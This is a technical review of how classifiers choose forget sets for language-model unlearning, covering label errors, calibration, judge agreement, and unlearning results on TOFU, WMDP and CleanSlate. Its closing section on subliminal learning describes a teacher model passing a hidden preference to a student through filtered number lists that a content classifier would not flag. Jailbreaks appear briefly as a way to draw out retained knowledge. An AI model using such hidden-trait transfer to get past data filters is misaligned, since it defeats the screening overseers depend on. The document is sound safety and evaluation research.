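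Some errors arise because developers misread what a label means. Anthropic's annotators marked the less harmful of two dialogues, so both could be harmful, but Zhu and colleagues had to turn these choices into separate labels of "harmless" and "harmful". The same problem can arise with PKU-SafeRLHF. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs of answers from that dataset and found the preferred answer unsafe in 82.2% of them. The dataset also labels each answer's safety separately, but a developer who used the preferred answers as harmless examples would train a classifier to pass harmful text.

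Many newer datasets take their labels from a language model. For example, *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) relabels BeaverTails with the guard model Granite Guardian and treats the results as ground truth. A test against these labels measures agreement with Granite Guardian, including its mistakes. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) uses a more careful method, in which three language models label each text and people decide the cases where the models disagree. This uses the annotators' time sensibly, but nobody checks the cases where all three models made the same mistake.

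### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match the true frequencies, so that about 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

To calculate it, we sort $N$ predictions into groups by confidence. Group $b$ has $n_b$ predictions, with accuracy $\text{acc}(b)$ and average confidence $\text{conf}(b)$.

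*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a calibration error of 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label. Temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same constant before converting it to a probability, reduced the error to 1.5%. This makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't change the ranking of the texts, so it can't separate harmful texts from harmless ones any better.

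The same paper tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Raising the threshold does almost nothing if nearly every flagged text has the same score. When the researchers allowed a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. Guards like this are a poor choice for scanning a corpus, where even that rate is usually too high.

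Some accurate guards are also overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its tests, but their scores were less reliable than those of the paper's own model. Qwen3Guard also had a much higher rate of mistakes with over 90% confidence. A high threshold wouldn't keep such mistakes out of a forget set.

A classifier that is well calibrated on its training data may not be on a corpus with a different base rate. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, but only one document in 1,000 is harmful in the corpus. In the training data, a score of 0.9 means the odds that an example is harmful are 9 to 1. In the corpus, the odds for the same score are 999 times lower, about 0.009 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

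That correction works only if harmful and harmless documents each look the same in the corpus as in the training data, and they often don't. Minamoto and colleagues' classifier, for example, was about half as precise on a larger collection of web pages as in cross-validation. Rewording can matter too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models gave different safety scores to paraphrases of the same answer.

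*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, concludes that calibration declines faster than accuracy when the data changes. It cites evidence that about 50 labelled examples from the new source can restore most of what was lost. But if only 0.1% of the documents in a corpus are harmful, a random sample of 50 would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. The developer would have to choose examples by classifier score and weight them to correct for that selection.

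A separate model that predicts when a guard is wrong doesn't solve the problem either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on 13 datasets they weren't trained on. Even the best calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 20 points on average.

### Do encoders or LLM judges agree better with people?

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared encoders with LLM judges on 42,899 answers that four recent language models gave to adversarial prompts. They trained the encoders on the majority vote of seven judges.

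| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best LLM judge | 74% | 79% | 0.77 |
| Encoder with 150 million weights | 52% | 58% | 0.55 |
| Encoder with 400 million weights | 30% | 85% | 0.45 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 19% | 99% | 0.32 |

The encoders fall in the middle, ahead of some much larger models. But the labels describe the prompts and nobody labelled the answers, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. A refusal of a harmful request could count as harmful. The precision and recall figures also imply that only about 5% of the answers had a harmful label, which is strange for a test built mostly from a benchmark of hazardous prompts.

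Comparisons that use human labels tend to favour LLM judges over encoders. In Minamoto and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-120b was more precise than ModernBERT, and GPT-4o and o3-mini outperformed Vectara's encoder on the summaries that Tamber and colleagues used. Both tasks require more than recognising a topic, so encoders may come closer to LLM judges on simpler tasks.

How well a judge agrees with people depends on the task. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

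$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The 82% agreement between BeaverTails annotators comes to about 0.63.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and two annotators judged whether 100 answers matched a reference, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.90 to 0.92. This task is relatively easy because there is a reference to compare against. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a judge and one annotator on whether 185 answers complied unsafely.

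*MUSE: A Run-Centric Platform for Multimodal Unified Safety Evaluation* (2026), which is unrelated to the unlearning benchmark of the same name, reports a harder test. GPT-5.2 and human annotators graded answers from long conversations on a five-level scale. In the primary comparison, kappa was 0.57 between GPT-5.2 and the annotators and 0.69 between two annotators, so GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other. Under another division of the scale, GPT-5.2 had the higher agreement, at 0.61 compared with 0.56 between two annotators. GPT-5.2 also labelled too many answers as compliant, with a recall of 94% and a precision of 58%.

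LLM judges often disagree with each other too. The seven judges that labelled Jeon and colleagues' training data had a kappa of 0.23 (in a version of the measure for larger groups), and Claude and a judge called StrongReject had a kappa of only 0.03. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges were unanimous on about 22% of roughly 280,000 answers, slightly less than the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. Two of those judges were small models with 4 and 8 billion weights, so stronger ones would probably agree more often. A developer should still check the particular judge and prompt against human labels, because good results for one judge are weak evidence about another.

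### Grading with the classifier that chose the forget set

A developer shouldn't grade an unlearned model with the classifier that chose its forget set, because the grade won't reveal the mistakes the classifier made during selection. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the classifier recognises 80 of those answers. If unlearning stops exactly those 80, the classifier will find none of the 20 harmful answers that remain, and any answers it does flag will be harmless.

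Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API to remove toxic documents from C4, trained models with 1.4 billion weights on the rest, and used Perspective API again to grade the models. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents and cut the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts from 16% to 4%. The chance fell to zero when they also screened the outputs and steered the model away from toxic text.

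Human raters also found less toxicity, so the improvement was real. But Perspective's scores became much less informative, because most of the outputs it still scored as toxic were false positives. Welbl and colleagues explain in a summary of the work that, under the strongest measures, the average human toxicity rating dropped to near zero among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75. For the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

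Perspective also gave a misleading comparison between dialects. By Perspective's scores, the strictly filtered model had a 22% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts when prompted with tweets in African-American English, compared with 14% for tweets in the dialect of white Americans. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both.

Chen and colleagues' unlearning results probably have the same weakness, because their "harmful scores" appear to come from the same reward model used to select the harmful pairs.

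Using a different classifier for grading helps only if it makes different mistakes. Welbl and colleagues screened outputs with a separate BERT model so that Perspective wouldn't do both the screening and the grading. But they trained that model on Civil Comments, whose labels were collected by Jigsaw, the company that makes Perspective, so the two classifiers probably share some errors.

Evaluating a judge with a panel that includes it can also be circular. Jeon and colleagues repeated their test on a smaller set of answers on which the judges largely agreed. Claude's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.999, mainly because Claude was on the panel that decided which answers to include. The encoders also scored much higher, at 0.80 to 0.90, which Jeon and colleagues take as evidence that noisy labels had lowered their earlier scores. That may be partly true, but keeping only the answers on which judges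 agree also removes most of the difficult ones.

Independent grading therefore needs some labels from people, who should not see the classifier's score or know which version of the model wrote an answer. They also need the information the task requires, such as a source for checking facts. If the classifier's scores determine which answers people read, the sample must include low-scoring answers and the developer must weight the results. Welbl and colleagues, for example, sampled extra high-scoring outputs and gave each less weight. Without weights, recall is particularly misleading because the sample contains too few of the answers that the classifier would normally pass.

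Several people should rate each answer if the category is subjective. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) recommends comparing the classifier with each rater separately and averaging the results, since a majority vote hides disagreement among them.

Human checking needn't be expensive. Zhu and colleagues report that Jigsaw paid 1.5 cents per judgement for Civil Comments. At that price, three judgements on each of 3,000 short texts would cost $135, although long documents and specialist subjects would cost far more.

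## What does a wrong forget set do to the model?

A forget set can omit samples that belong in it, and it can include samples that don't. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the two mistakes separately on 20 of the fictitious authors from TOFU. They took 15 facts about each author, written as questions and answers, and divided them into three groups of five:

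- **Requested facts**, which the model has learned and the forget set contains.
- **Omitted facts**, which the model has learned but the forget set leaves out.
- **Never-learned facts**, which someone asks the model to forget although it never trained on them.

They trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on the requested and omitted facts, along with everything about the other 180 authors, which served as the retain set. Then they ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on the requested facts alone and once with the never-learned facts added. The table gives the average probability the model assigned to the correct answers.

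| Forget set | Requested facts | Omitted facts | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Requested facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Requested and never-learned facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

The model forgot the omitted facts only about as much as it forgot facts about the other 180 authors, which it was meant to keep. Unlearning five facts about a person therefore had almost no more effect on five other facts about that person than on facts about other people.

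Adding the never-learned facts barely improved forgetting, but it lowered the score on the retain set from 0.658 to 0.412. Both runs had 60 steps, so longer training can't explain the extra damage.

### Why omitted facts survive

Both results follow from how one step of gradient ascent changes the weights. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_F$. If the step is small, the loss on any other set $D$, with gradient $g_D$, changes by

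$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. Suppose a model has only two weights, with $g_F = (3, 1)$, $g_D = (0, 1)$ and $\eta = 0.01$. The loss on the forget set would rise by $0.01 \times (9 + 1) = 0.10$, and the loss on $D$ by only $0.01 \times (0 + 1) = 0.01$. The loss on $D$ would rise more if the two gradients pointed in more similar directions.

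Kim and colleagues recalculated these inner products at every step and subtracted the effect on the retain set, to separate targeted forgetting from general damage. The remaining effect on requested facts rose sharply, while the effect on omitted facts stayed near zero. Inside the model, two facts about the same author, such as her birthplace and her father's job, apparently share little beyond what they share with facts about anyone else.

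*UIPE* (2025) seems to contradict this, since gradient ascent on a set of target facts also made a model forget related knowledge, up to a point. But recall of the omitted facts declined in the TOFU experiment too, and only the comparison with the retain set showed that the decline was general. A general decline may also explain the ripple effect in *PrivUn*, where the researchers couldn't make this comparison because they had no contact details that the model was supposed to keep.

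Omitting some facts from a forget set matters because the model can use them to work out the fact it was meant to forget. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compares forget sets that include such supporting facts with sets that don't, using 236 examples in each. On a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, including the supporting facts improved the forgetting score for all five algorithms, for example from 0.716 to 0.883 for NPO with a retain loss. It also lowered all five scores for preserving nearby knowledge, from 0.924 to 0.891 in the NPO example. A classifier that scores each text separately would have trouble finding supporting facts, because a fact may be harmful only in combination with another.

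### Why never-learned facts do damage

When the forget set mixes requested facts $L$ with never-learned facts $N$, its gradient is the average of theirs, weighted by their numbers. The change in the loss on the retain set then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}(\text{retain}) \approx \eta\,\frac{|L|}{|L|+|N|}\,\langle g_L, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle + \eta\,\frac{|N|}{|L|+|N|}\,\langle g_N, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle.$$

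Kim and colleagues found that the inner product was much larger for the never-learned facts. Their explanation is that the gradient of a learned fact points mainly at the model's memory of that fact. The model has no such memory of a never-learned fact, so that fact's gradient overlaps with whatever the model uses to answer questions in general.

Gradient sizes probably add to the problem. In gradient ascent, they are largest for answers to which the model already assigns low probability, so facts it never learned could dominate the early steps. NPO wouldn't prevent this at first, because its weight starts at 1 for every sample, learned or not.

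A classifier's false positives are often a different kind of mistake, namely harmless text that the model does know. The TOFU experiment didn't include any such text, but the algorithm can't distinguish a harmless fact from a requested one. A fact about vaccines included by mistake would presumably fade to around 0.3, as the requested facts did, and the model would also be damaged more generally.

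Harmless text in the forget set can also weaken the forgetting. The forget documents in *RESTOR* (2024) contain false facts surrounded by unrelated text. Gradient ascent and a variant of it worked better when the forget set contained only the false facts, while NPO did about equally well either way. A developer whose classifier flags a whole document because of one chunk should therefore consider putting only that chunk in the forget set.

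### An automatic filter compared with experts

*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* tests automatic selection fairly directly. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to filter two public corpora, the Pile and TxT360, for documents about biosecurity, then compared the resulting forget set with the papers that experts had chosen for WMDP. They tried three unlearning methods (RMU, RR and ELM) on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which initially scored 67.5% and 71.0% on hazardous biology. They measured the effect on general ability as the average percentage change in scores on tests of mathematics, trivia and general knowledge.

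| Model and method | Hazardous biology, expert set | Hazardous biology, filtered set | General ability, expert set | General ability, filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 30.9% | 31.7% | −5.2% | −11.2% |
| Mistral, RR | 28.0% | 37.5% | +0.3% | −22.4% |
| Mistral, ELM | 32.3% | 30.6% | −14.5% | −24.8% |
| Llama 3, RMU | 27.8% | 56.7% | −4.2% | −10.4% |
| Llama 3, RR | 29.2% | 26.8% | −6.2% | −16.6% |
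| Llama 3, ELM | 56.7% | 39.6% | −1.3% | −15.8% |

Unlearning on the filtered set reduced general ability more than unlearning on the expert set in all six cases, and in three of them it also removed less of the hazardous knowledge. With RR, Mistral's score on college biology fell from 72.9% to 25.0%, which is chance level, after unlearning on the filtered set, but only to 69.7% after unlearning on the expert set. On cybersecurity, the filtered set reduced general ability more than WMDP's own set in four of six cases.

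We'd expect the model to lose college biology if the filter had let a lot of ordinary biology into the forget set. But this comparison can't prove that false positives caused the loss, because web documents also differ from scientific papers in style, length and quality.

### Damaged text that keeps its topic

In other experiments, bad data seems to affect unlearning far less. Wang and colleagues corrupted the WMDP forget set in several ways before running RMU on Zephyr-7B. They masked a random 30% of the tokens, had a language model rewrite every text, or had it rewrite them with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that identifies machine-written text).

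| Forget set | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Original texts | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens masked | 33.8% | 56.3% |
| Rewritten | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| Rewritten with a KGW watermark | 31.3% | 56.9% |
| Rewritten with a SynthID watermark | 32.2% | 56.8% |

The questions the models failed also overlapped by more than 93% between the original forget set and each spoiled version. Forgetting got noticeably worse only when the researchers masked more than about 30% of the tokens or made the watermark so strong that the text became clumsy. Results on the Harry Potter novels were a little less reassuring, because after unlearning with NPO, the model's score on material it should have kept was 57.2 with the original text but 50.7 with the rewritten text.

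To explain the stability, Wang and colleagues had a language model mark the words in each text that mattered most for biosecurity. In their examples, about 89% to 95% of these words remained after the changes. For instance, a passage on vaccine research that loses the word "rabies" still mentions measles, anthrax and Ebola. Unlearning on the marked words alone also worked about as well as unlearning on the full texts.

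This kind of noise doesn't test the effect of a classifier's mistakes, because every text in the spoiled forget sets is still about the right subject, whereas a false positive is an intact text that shouldn't be there. The experiment should reassure a developer whose forget set contains badly scanned or paraphrased documents, but it provides no evidence that a forget set can safely contain 30% harmless documents.

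### When a small sample is enough

Low recall is also harmless for some targets. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, ran unlearning on small random samples of the usual forget sets. When they used RMU to unlearn hazardous biology, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 64.7% to 30.5% with the full forget set and to an average of 28.0% with a random 5% of it. The two MMLU scores were within a point of each other.

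RMU normally makes one pass through the data, but with a 1% sample it took more than 70 to reach a similar result. Three more elaborate ways of choosing the sample, including one that favoured the texts the model had memorised best, did not beat random choice by more than the normal variation between runs. Pal and colleagues report that even the standard RMU run on WMDP uses only the first 600 articles.

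This is hard to reconcile with the TOFU experiment, where the model kept facts that the forget set omitted. Pal and colleagues suggest that small samples are enough because the texts in these forget sets are correlated, and that the effect might mostly disappear if the texts were independent.

The gradient formula shows why correlation would matter. Suppose the gradient of each unwanted sample is $c + e_i$, where $c$ is a part that all the samples share and $e_i$ is a part of its own, at right angles to $c$ and to the other samples' own parts. If the forget set has $n$ samples, one step raises the loss on sample $j$ by

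$$\eta\,\|c\|^2 \;\text{ if } j \text{ is omitted}, \qquad \eta\left(\|c\|^2 + \frac{\|e_j\|^2}{n}\right) \;\text{ if } j \text{ is included}.$$

The effect on omitted samples doesn't depend on $n$. Papers about dangerous viruses share vocabulary and knowledge, so $c$ should be large, and unlearning a few hundred of them can push the model away from thousands of others. Facts about one invented author have little in common beyond what they share with facts about every other author, so the forget set has to contain each fact that the model should lose.

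The shared part probably also causes the damage to neighbouring subjects. Pal and colleagues show a text from the WMDP forget set about the bacteria that doctors most often find in urine samples. After unlearning, the model continued the text with strings of symbols. Anyone who uses a model for medical questions would want it to keep that knowledge.

The split between topics and facts isn't exact. Small samples also reduced word-for-word recall of the Harry Potter novels and of news articles, where each passage is a separate text. Passages from the novels share characters and style, but some of this effect may be general damage to the model.

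A small forget set has one known drawback, even when the aim is to remove a topic. When Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on up to 600 unrelated examples, such as school mathematics problems, the hazardous knowledge partly returned. In some of these tests, it returned faster and more fully in models that had unlearned from a small sample.

### Asking the model what it knows

If the trouble comes from a mismatch between the forget set and the model's memory, a developer could build the forget set by questioning the model. Kim and colleagues do this with a method called CONFS, which needs only a person's name:

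1. **Confession.** The model lists everything it remembers about the person. CONFS repeats this five times, since one list is rarely complete.
2. **Splitting.** GPT-4o breaks the lists into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "birth city" and "Taipei".
3. **Reconfession.** Some objects have details of their own. If the model has named a book, CONFS asks it for the year of publication, and stops if the model doesn't know.
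4. **Questions.** GPT-4o turns each fact into one or two questions with short answers.
5. **Verification.** The model answers each question five more times. A DeBERTa classifier estimates how likely each new answer is to contradict the original one, and CONFS discards the fact if the average reaches 0.7.

The last step of CONFS uses the consistency check from SelfCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT flags unstable answers as suspected hallucinations, whereas CONFS removes them from the forget set because the model probably never learned them. CONFS keeps a false answer in the forget set if the model gives it consistently, since users would still receive it.

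Building the set takes about four minutes per person on one processor. Kim and colleagues compared the results with the 400 question-answer pairs that TOFU provides for the 20 authors. One alternative was to simply ask for questions and answers about each person, and another was to copy the method of RWKU, a benchmark on forgetting real celebrities. The last two columns give the probability of correct answers after gradient ascent.

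| Forget set | Pairs | Precision | Recall | Facts to forget | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's own | 400 | – | – | 0.303 | 0.331 |
| Plain request | 392 | 9% | 18% | 0.540 | 0.527 |
| RWKU method | 4,000 | 26% | 16% | 0.385 | 0.368 |
| CONFS without verification | 757 | 23% | 38% | 0.364 | 0.589 |
| CONFS | 300 | 43% | 38% | 0.372 | 0.621 |

Verification nearly doubled precision and left recall unchanged, so almost everything it discarded was outside TOFU's set. CONFS came fairly close to TOFU's own set on forgetting and did much less damage to the retain set.

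The measured recall of 38% is probably too low. The comparison counts a TOFU answer as recalled only if a single CONFS question covers all of it, and many TOFU answers combine several facts, such as a full name and a birthplace. The unlearning results also suggest an undercount. If the model had completely forgotten 38% of the facts and the other 62% had faded only as much as the retain set, the average probability would be $0.62 \times 0.621 \approx 0.385$, which is slightly higher than the measured value.

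The results fit the theory of never-learned facts less well. In a separate diagnostic test, Kim and colleagues found that damage to the retain set rose with the share of never-learned facts. The loss increased by 0.11 for CONFS (54% never-learned), 0.31 for the RWKU method (68%) and 3.53 for the plain request (91%). But in the table above, the plain request did less damage than the RWKU method, and TOFU's own set did the most, although it contains no never-learned facts. The number of pairs, their wording and the amount of training must matter too.

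Verification had mixed results with other algorithms. It raised the retain set's probability from 0.499 to 0.681 with NPO, but lowered it from 0.892 to 0.781 with a version of gradient ascent that included a retain loss. On ten real celebrities, CONFS was only marginally better than the RWKU method with gradient ascent or NPO.

### BiForget

CONFS handles facts about named people or things. In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) present BiForget, a method that also covers whole subjects. They distinguish forgetting a domain, such as biosecurity, from forgetting an instance, such as one person's phone number.

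To target a single statement, the model rewrites it in many ways so that unlearning doesn't just suppress one wording. To target a domain, the model lists key concepts and writes short passages about them until new passages add little variety. BiForget then tries to draw out text these steps missed, using 1,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and 1,000 samples from a memorisation test, which keeps an answer if even its least likely tokens have a fairly high probability.

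Here are the results for RMU on Llama 3 8B:

| Forget set | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 71.1% | 47.2% | 63.8% |
| Expert-curated | 28.4% | 26.3% | 59.1% |
| Filtered by GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 46.9% | 49.4% |
| BiForget | 26.5% | 28.6% | 62.7% |

BiForget matched the expert set on biology and preserved more general knowledge, with well under half as much text. It did slightly worse on cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of that subject, which makes the forget samples it writes worse. The advantage in general knowledge depends on the unlearning algorithm. With ELM, the model scored 57.3% on MMLU after BiForget and 61.6% after the expert set.

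A good forget set didn't make up for a bad algorithm. On Harry Potter, plain gradient ascent reduced the model's score on other material to below 1 with every forget set. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model raised the score to 20.7 with BiForget's forget set and 12.0 with the text of the novels. A model retrained without the novels scored 74.5.

### What a classifier could still contribute

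Both methods already rely on a classifier or something close to one. CONFS uses DeBERTa for verification, and BiForget has to check that each passage it generates for a domain is about that domain, which an encoder could do with little compute.

A classifier is also needed when nobody knows which names or topics to ask the model about. CONFS starts from a name and BiForget from a subject or a statement, but a corpus may contain the medical records of thousands of people who don't know about the model and so wouldn't supply their names. A classifier could scan the corpus for those names, and questioning the model could then show which records it has memorized.

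The same order would help with any forget set built by a classifier. After the scan, the developer could test whether the model reproduces each flagged fact and drop those it can't reproduce. This would take facts the model never learned out of the forget set, but it would leave in harmless text the model has learned well, such as the boiling point of water. Someone would still have to decide that the model should keep that text. For a behaviour such as insulting people, there is no fact to recall, so the test would have to use the model's own answers to prompts.

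### Benchmarks that leave the target unclear

All these comparisons assume that we know what the model should forget. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that popular benchmarks often leave this ambiguous. When the target is a general concept, the benchmark may provide no definite set of data to unlearn, so the test questions define the target. Researchers can then fit their methods to those questions, even unintentionally.

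The ambiguity affects the retain set too. If some retain questions depend on the material to be forgotten, successful unlearning should lower the retain score, but the drop would be counted as damage. In WMDP, for example, hazardous knowledge about viruses is the target, while general virology questions measure what the model keeps. A classifier that flags a chapter on how viruses enter cells may be right or wrong, depending on where the developer draws the line between hazardous and general virology.

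Most benchmarks also keep forget questions and retain questions well apart. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods with separate sets. When the researchers wrote ordinary questions that involved both kinds of material, some models revealed information they had supposedly forgotten, and others failed on information they were meant to keep. A model trained to unlearn a forget set with many false positives close to the target could therefore score well on a standard benchmark, because few of the retain questions cover the area that was damaged.

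## Does removing the flagged text remove the behaviour?

A classifier finds text that resembles an unwanted behaviour, which isn't necessarily the text that causes it. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) uses the CleanSlate benchmark to show how much this difference can matter.

Each test starts with a request to stop a model from reciting certain works, usually 50, drawn from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. A selector receives the text of those works, searches a large corpus and returns a forget set for an unlearning algorithm. Jha and colleagues then count the passages that are still extractable. A passage is extractable if the model, given 100 characters of the work, continues with exactly the next 100 at a probability of at least 0.001. The model should still be able to recite all the other works and answer questions about the works in the request, such as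 where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

### The many copies of one song

Jha and colleagues show that the words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear well outside lyrics websites, including in a Python file, a restaurant review and a newspaper report about a flash mob. In one corpus used late in training, matches of five or more words cover 94.2% of the song and come from at least 147 documents. A selector that looked only for full copies would miss most of these documents.

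About 20% of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matches a corpus that predates its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Another of his songs, "Drive", came out after Llama 3.1 8B, so the training corpus contains no copy of it to remove. The model still gives parts of the chorus a high probability, because the chorus repeats itself and the first 100 characters make the next 100 easy to predict.

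Jha and colleagues tested three selectors that search the corpus by resemblance. Two use BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, and one looks for exact matches. A fourth selector, included for comparison, uses the test passages themselves as the forget set instead of searching the corpus. The table shows averages over six models, all unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO.

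| Selector | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall, other works | Change on six ability tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
| BM25, late-stage text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 |
| Exact matches, late-stage text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 |
| Test passages | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 |

On average, the search methods suppressed other works slightly more than the works requested for removal. Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of this, since it lost 51% to 56% of the extractable passages from other works and at most 29% from the requested ones. Only the largest model, with 32 billion weights, clearly lost a larger share from the requested works.

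The result depends on the unlearning algorithm as well as the search method. When Jha and colleagues ran three algorithms on the same BM25 forget sets, the average fall for the requested works across three models was 10.5% with SimNPO, 32.8% with RMU and 98.2% with UNDIAL. But UNDIAL, which trains the model to copy a version of itself that is less confident in the forget text, also suppressed 83.5% of the passages from other works.

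The retain set may explain part of this collateral damage. It consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages in every run, so the algorithm wasn't trained to preserve other lyrics. The forget sets also differed in size. For the largest model, BM25 supplied about 2,700 passages and the test-passage selector about 67,000, so the test-passage selector's runs had many more training steps.

These selectors all search for a particular work, so none of them is a classifier, which learns a category from labelled examples. A classifier for song lyrics couldn't separate the requested songs from other songs. CleanSlate therefore gives no error rate for classifiers. It does show that a selector's precision and recall alone can't predict the result of unlearning, because the same forget set produced anything from slight to almost complete suppression. A developer who wanted to suppress a whole category would even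 welcome some of the spread to other works.

### Influence functions

A more direct way to find the cause of an output is to estimate how the output would change if the model had trained without a given text. Retraining once for every text is impossible, so influence functions approximate the answer from the finished model. Let $f$ be the log-probability of the unwanted output and $L(z)$ the loss on training example $z$. If training had given $z$ slightly more weight, $f$ would have changed in proportion to

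$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

The two gradients are the directions in which changing the weights raises $f$ and $L(z)$ fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives less importance to directions in which the rest of the data strongly constrains the weights. A positive $I(z)$ means that the example made the output more likely.

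For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for each example, which takes about as much compute as training on it. Scanning the whole corpus this way would therefore take roughly as much compute as pretraining the model again, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' entire filter used under 1% of the compute for training. A developer could reduce the compute by calculating influence only for documents already picked out by a less demanding method, but this would overlook any cause that method had missed.

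Influence estimates can also understate the effect of removing repeated text. Suppose a model predicts by simple counting, and a line from a song follows its opening words 147 times out of 150, giving it a probability of 98%. Removing one copy lowers that probability by about 0.013 percentage points. Adding up 147 such effects predicts a fall of about 2 points, but removing all 147 copies would lower the probability to zero.

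Influence estimates will probably disagree with content labels fairly often. A page that explains why a slur is hurtful might make a model less likely to use it, even if a classifier flags the page for containing the slur. Rathi and Radford cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who found that influence also varies a lot from one token to the next. A single label for a whole document therefore hides much of the variation.

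For word-for-word recitation, resemblance is at least a reasonable clue to influence. In the works that Jha and colleagues examined closely, the passages with the most matches in the corpus also tended to be the most extractable. But they don't claim that the matching documents caused the recitation, and they cite research in which models completed texts verbatim after all exact matches had been removed from training. They describe estimating influence over trillions of tokens as an open challenge, so CleanSlate leaves open how often resemblance and influence estimates would select the same documents.

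### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the text that changes a model bears no visible resemblance to the change. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, such as wolves, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
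2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without seeing the instruction about wolves.
4. The researchers ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards, the figure rose to 50.4% in the standard setup and 97.9% when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) identified the model as ChatGPT. A classifier for text about wolves would have flagged nothing, since the training data contained only numbers.

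The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues trained the students with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The preference for wolves was strongest at middle ranks and weaker at low and high ones. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

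Transfer also required similar system prompts in training and testing. After training with Qwen's default prompt, the student mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of answers when tested without a system prompt. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That fits the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Since pretraining changes all the weights, these results give little reason to fear that hidden preferences will get past a corpus filter. They matter more to a developer who fine-tunes a model on another model's answers after checking them only with a content classifier.

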